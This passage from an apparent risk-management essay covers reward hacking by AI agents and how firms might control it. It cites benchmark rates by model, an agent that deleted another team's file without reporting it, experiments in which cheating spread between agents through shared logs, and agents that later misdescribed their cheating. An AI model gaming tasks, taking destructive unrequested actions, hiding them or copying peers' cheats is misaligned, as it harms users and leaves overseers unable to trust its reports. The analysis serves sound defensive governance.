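The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, suggests that the differences are large. One of its benchmarks tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios for reward hacking, which means getting a good result by a forbidden or unintended shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

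The table gives the results for five of the models. Its last column is based on the assumption that the insurer's agent handles 5,000 tasks a year and that one in 100 offers a tempting shortcut, which makes 50 opportunities a year.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Cases in 1,000 test runs | Cases a year at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 41 | 2 |
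| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 80 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 509 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 628 | 31 |

Given the same tasks and permissions, one model cheats 8 times in 1,000 runs and another 628 times, yet an access list would look identical for both. Security specialists can fairly reply that limits on damage work whatever the cause, but at the insurer those limits would be needed about once every two and a half years with the first model and more than twice a month with the second.

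The ratio between the models is more informative than the levels. Gray Swan calls the tasks "ordinary", but each scenario had to offer a way to cheat in order to measure anything, and much office work offers none. The insurer's one in 100 is invented. If the true figure were one in 1,000, every number in the last column would fall to a tenth of its value, but the ratio between the models would stay the same, provided they behaved at work roughly as they did in the tests.

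Small gaps between models are less reliable. Plausible values for Claude Opus 5.5 range from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to the 8.0 percent measured for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells private evaluations to developers, though it pays for the public tests itself.

Some cheating is hard to explain as errors by weaker models, though these results could be read that way. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their written reasoning, so these agents have not overlooked the instruction.

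Changing a model's surroundings also reduces cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring function. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, without making the agents less successful. That implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The result supports security teams' preference for limits outside the model. A firm can use both measures, and it should close the shortcuts it can anticipate whichever model it uses.

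### Cheating that spreads

All these figures describe agents working alone, but many firms now have agents that read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads between agents.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The rules forbade code written just to satisfy a particular test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent would therefore fail the test or report it. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone.

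Vaid then let agents open a file of their teammates' earlier work, in which software marked any code that passed the tests as "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even a statement that passing code would be accepted had an effect, and 30 of the 68 agents that received it while working alone cheated.

Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the file did not show whether the cheat had passed, and 82 percent cheated when the file marked it as accepted.

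Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one.

Suppose the insurer has several agents that share a log of completed deletions. When the clerk approves 300 requests at once, the false "duplicate" entry for Hartley is marked as approved, like the accurate ones. Other agents can then read it as an example of how to get a difficult file deleted. No permission setting would prevent this, because the agents need the log to avoid repeating each other's work.

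This extension to an insurance office is a guess. Vaid tested only programming tasks, each with one faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the networks, cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one developer's models may not always be safer.

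### What a fuller framework would contain

These results point to five additions. The simplest is to treat the choice of model as a control. Microsoft comes nearest by asking which model should handle each request, but the answer usually depends on cost and ability. A risk register could name the model and version behind each agent, give the model's published results on rule-breaking, and require a new review when the vendor changes the model. One score would not be enough. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against hidden instructions from outsiders, so the best model for an agent that reads strangers' emails may not be the best for one that works towards a target.

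The deployer should also test behaviour on its own tasks, because public benchmarks don't include details such as open insurance claims or a 30-day refund limit. The insurer could put records that cannot pass validation into a copy of its database, tell the agent to reduce the number of invalid records to zero, and see what it does. Vaid's results are a reason to repeat the test with several agents sharing a log, since an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.

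Registers should also allow for faults that every copy of a model shares. Imagine 20 agents, each with a 2 percent chance of mishandling some new kind of record. The expected number of failures is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4

whether the agents fail independently or all together. Likelihood multiplied by severity gives the same score in both cases. If they fail independently, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one goes wrong, and it will usually be only one. If they share the fault, there is a 2 percent chance that all 20 go wrong on the same day. A cap of 20 deletions a day for each agent would then allow 400. The firm needs an entry for the model itself and a cap on all its copies combined.

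A way to report failures to the developer would help with those too rare for any one customer to recognise as a pattern. Many users currently post their complaints on public sites. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 such reports, including 622 of destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well. A developer could learn more from a short form giving the model version, the instruction, the limit and the log, with customers' names removed.

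The last addition is a field in the firm's incident records for failures that begin with the model. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, already uses the MIT scheme's labels for cause and intent, so a firm could copy them. The field should allow several causes for one incident. The record should also keep the agent's written reasoning, since Thaman found an explicit rationale for the shortcut in 72 percent of cheating episodes.

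An agent's own account after the event is weaker evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating without prompting any of them to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five did and, when asked afterwards, described this as wrong less than half the time.

### Objections

Small firms can test models for large differences, though not for fine ones. By the sample-size formula for comparing two shares, telling a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs from one that cheats in 4.1 percent takes about 350 runs of each. But a model that cheats in 62.8 percent of runs has only about a one-in-20,000 chance of getting through ten runs without cheating, compared with 92 percent for a model that cheats in 0.8 percent. The furniture shop could therefore rule out the worst models in an afternoon and leave the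 ranking of the best to Gray Swan or a trade association. A firm that rents a finished agent may not be able to choose the model, but it can ask the vendor which one it uses.

A more serious objection is that test results may not carry over to the office. In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones, so a good score may only mean that the test was easy. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. And the problems that tests measure may differ from those users experience. Reward hacking makes up only 6 percent of the public complaints, while 43 percent concern overeagerness, where an agent does more than the user wanted.

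Some evidence points the other way. Faisal reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that cheating on small tasks is a warning about how a model will handle important work. Neither source shows how often an agent will misbehave in a particular office. The sensible course is for a firm to use public tests to avoid bad models and its own tests to look for particular failures, without relying on either to predict next year's losses.

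Blaming the model can also excuse careless management. Elish described operators who take the blame for a machine, but a company could as easily blame the machine. For a manager who gave an agent far too much access, "the AI misbehaved" would be a convenient explanation, much as "user error" was for Amazon. The October guidance partly addresses this by separating the source of an incident from who was at fault, and an incident record could have a field for each.

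Treating the choice of model as a control would also make the excuse harder to use. Alongside the agent, the record would name whoever in the firm approved the model, with access to its published results, and whoever set its target.
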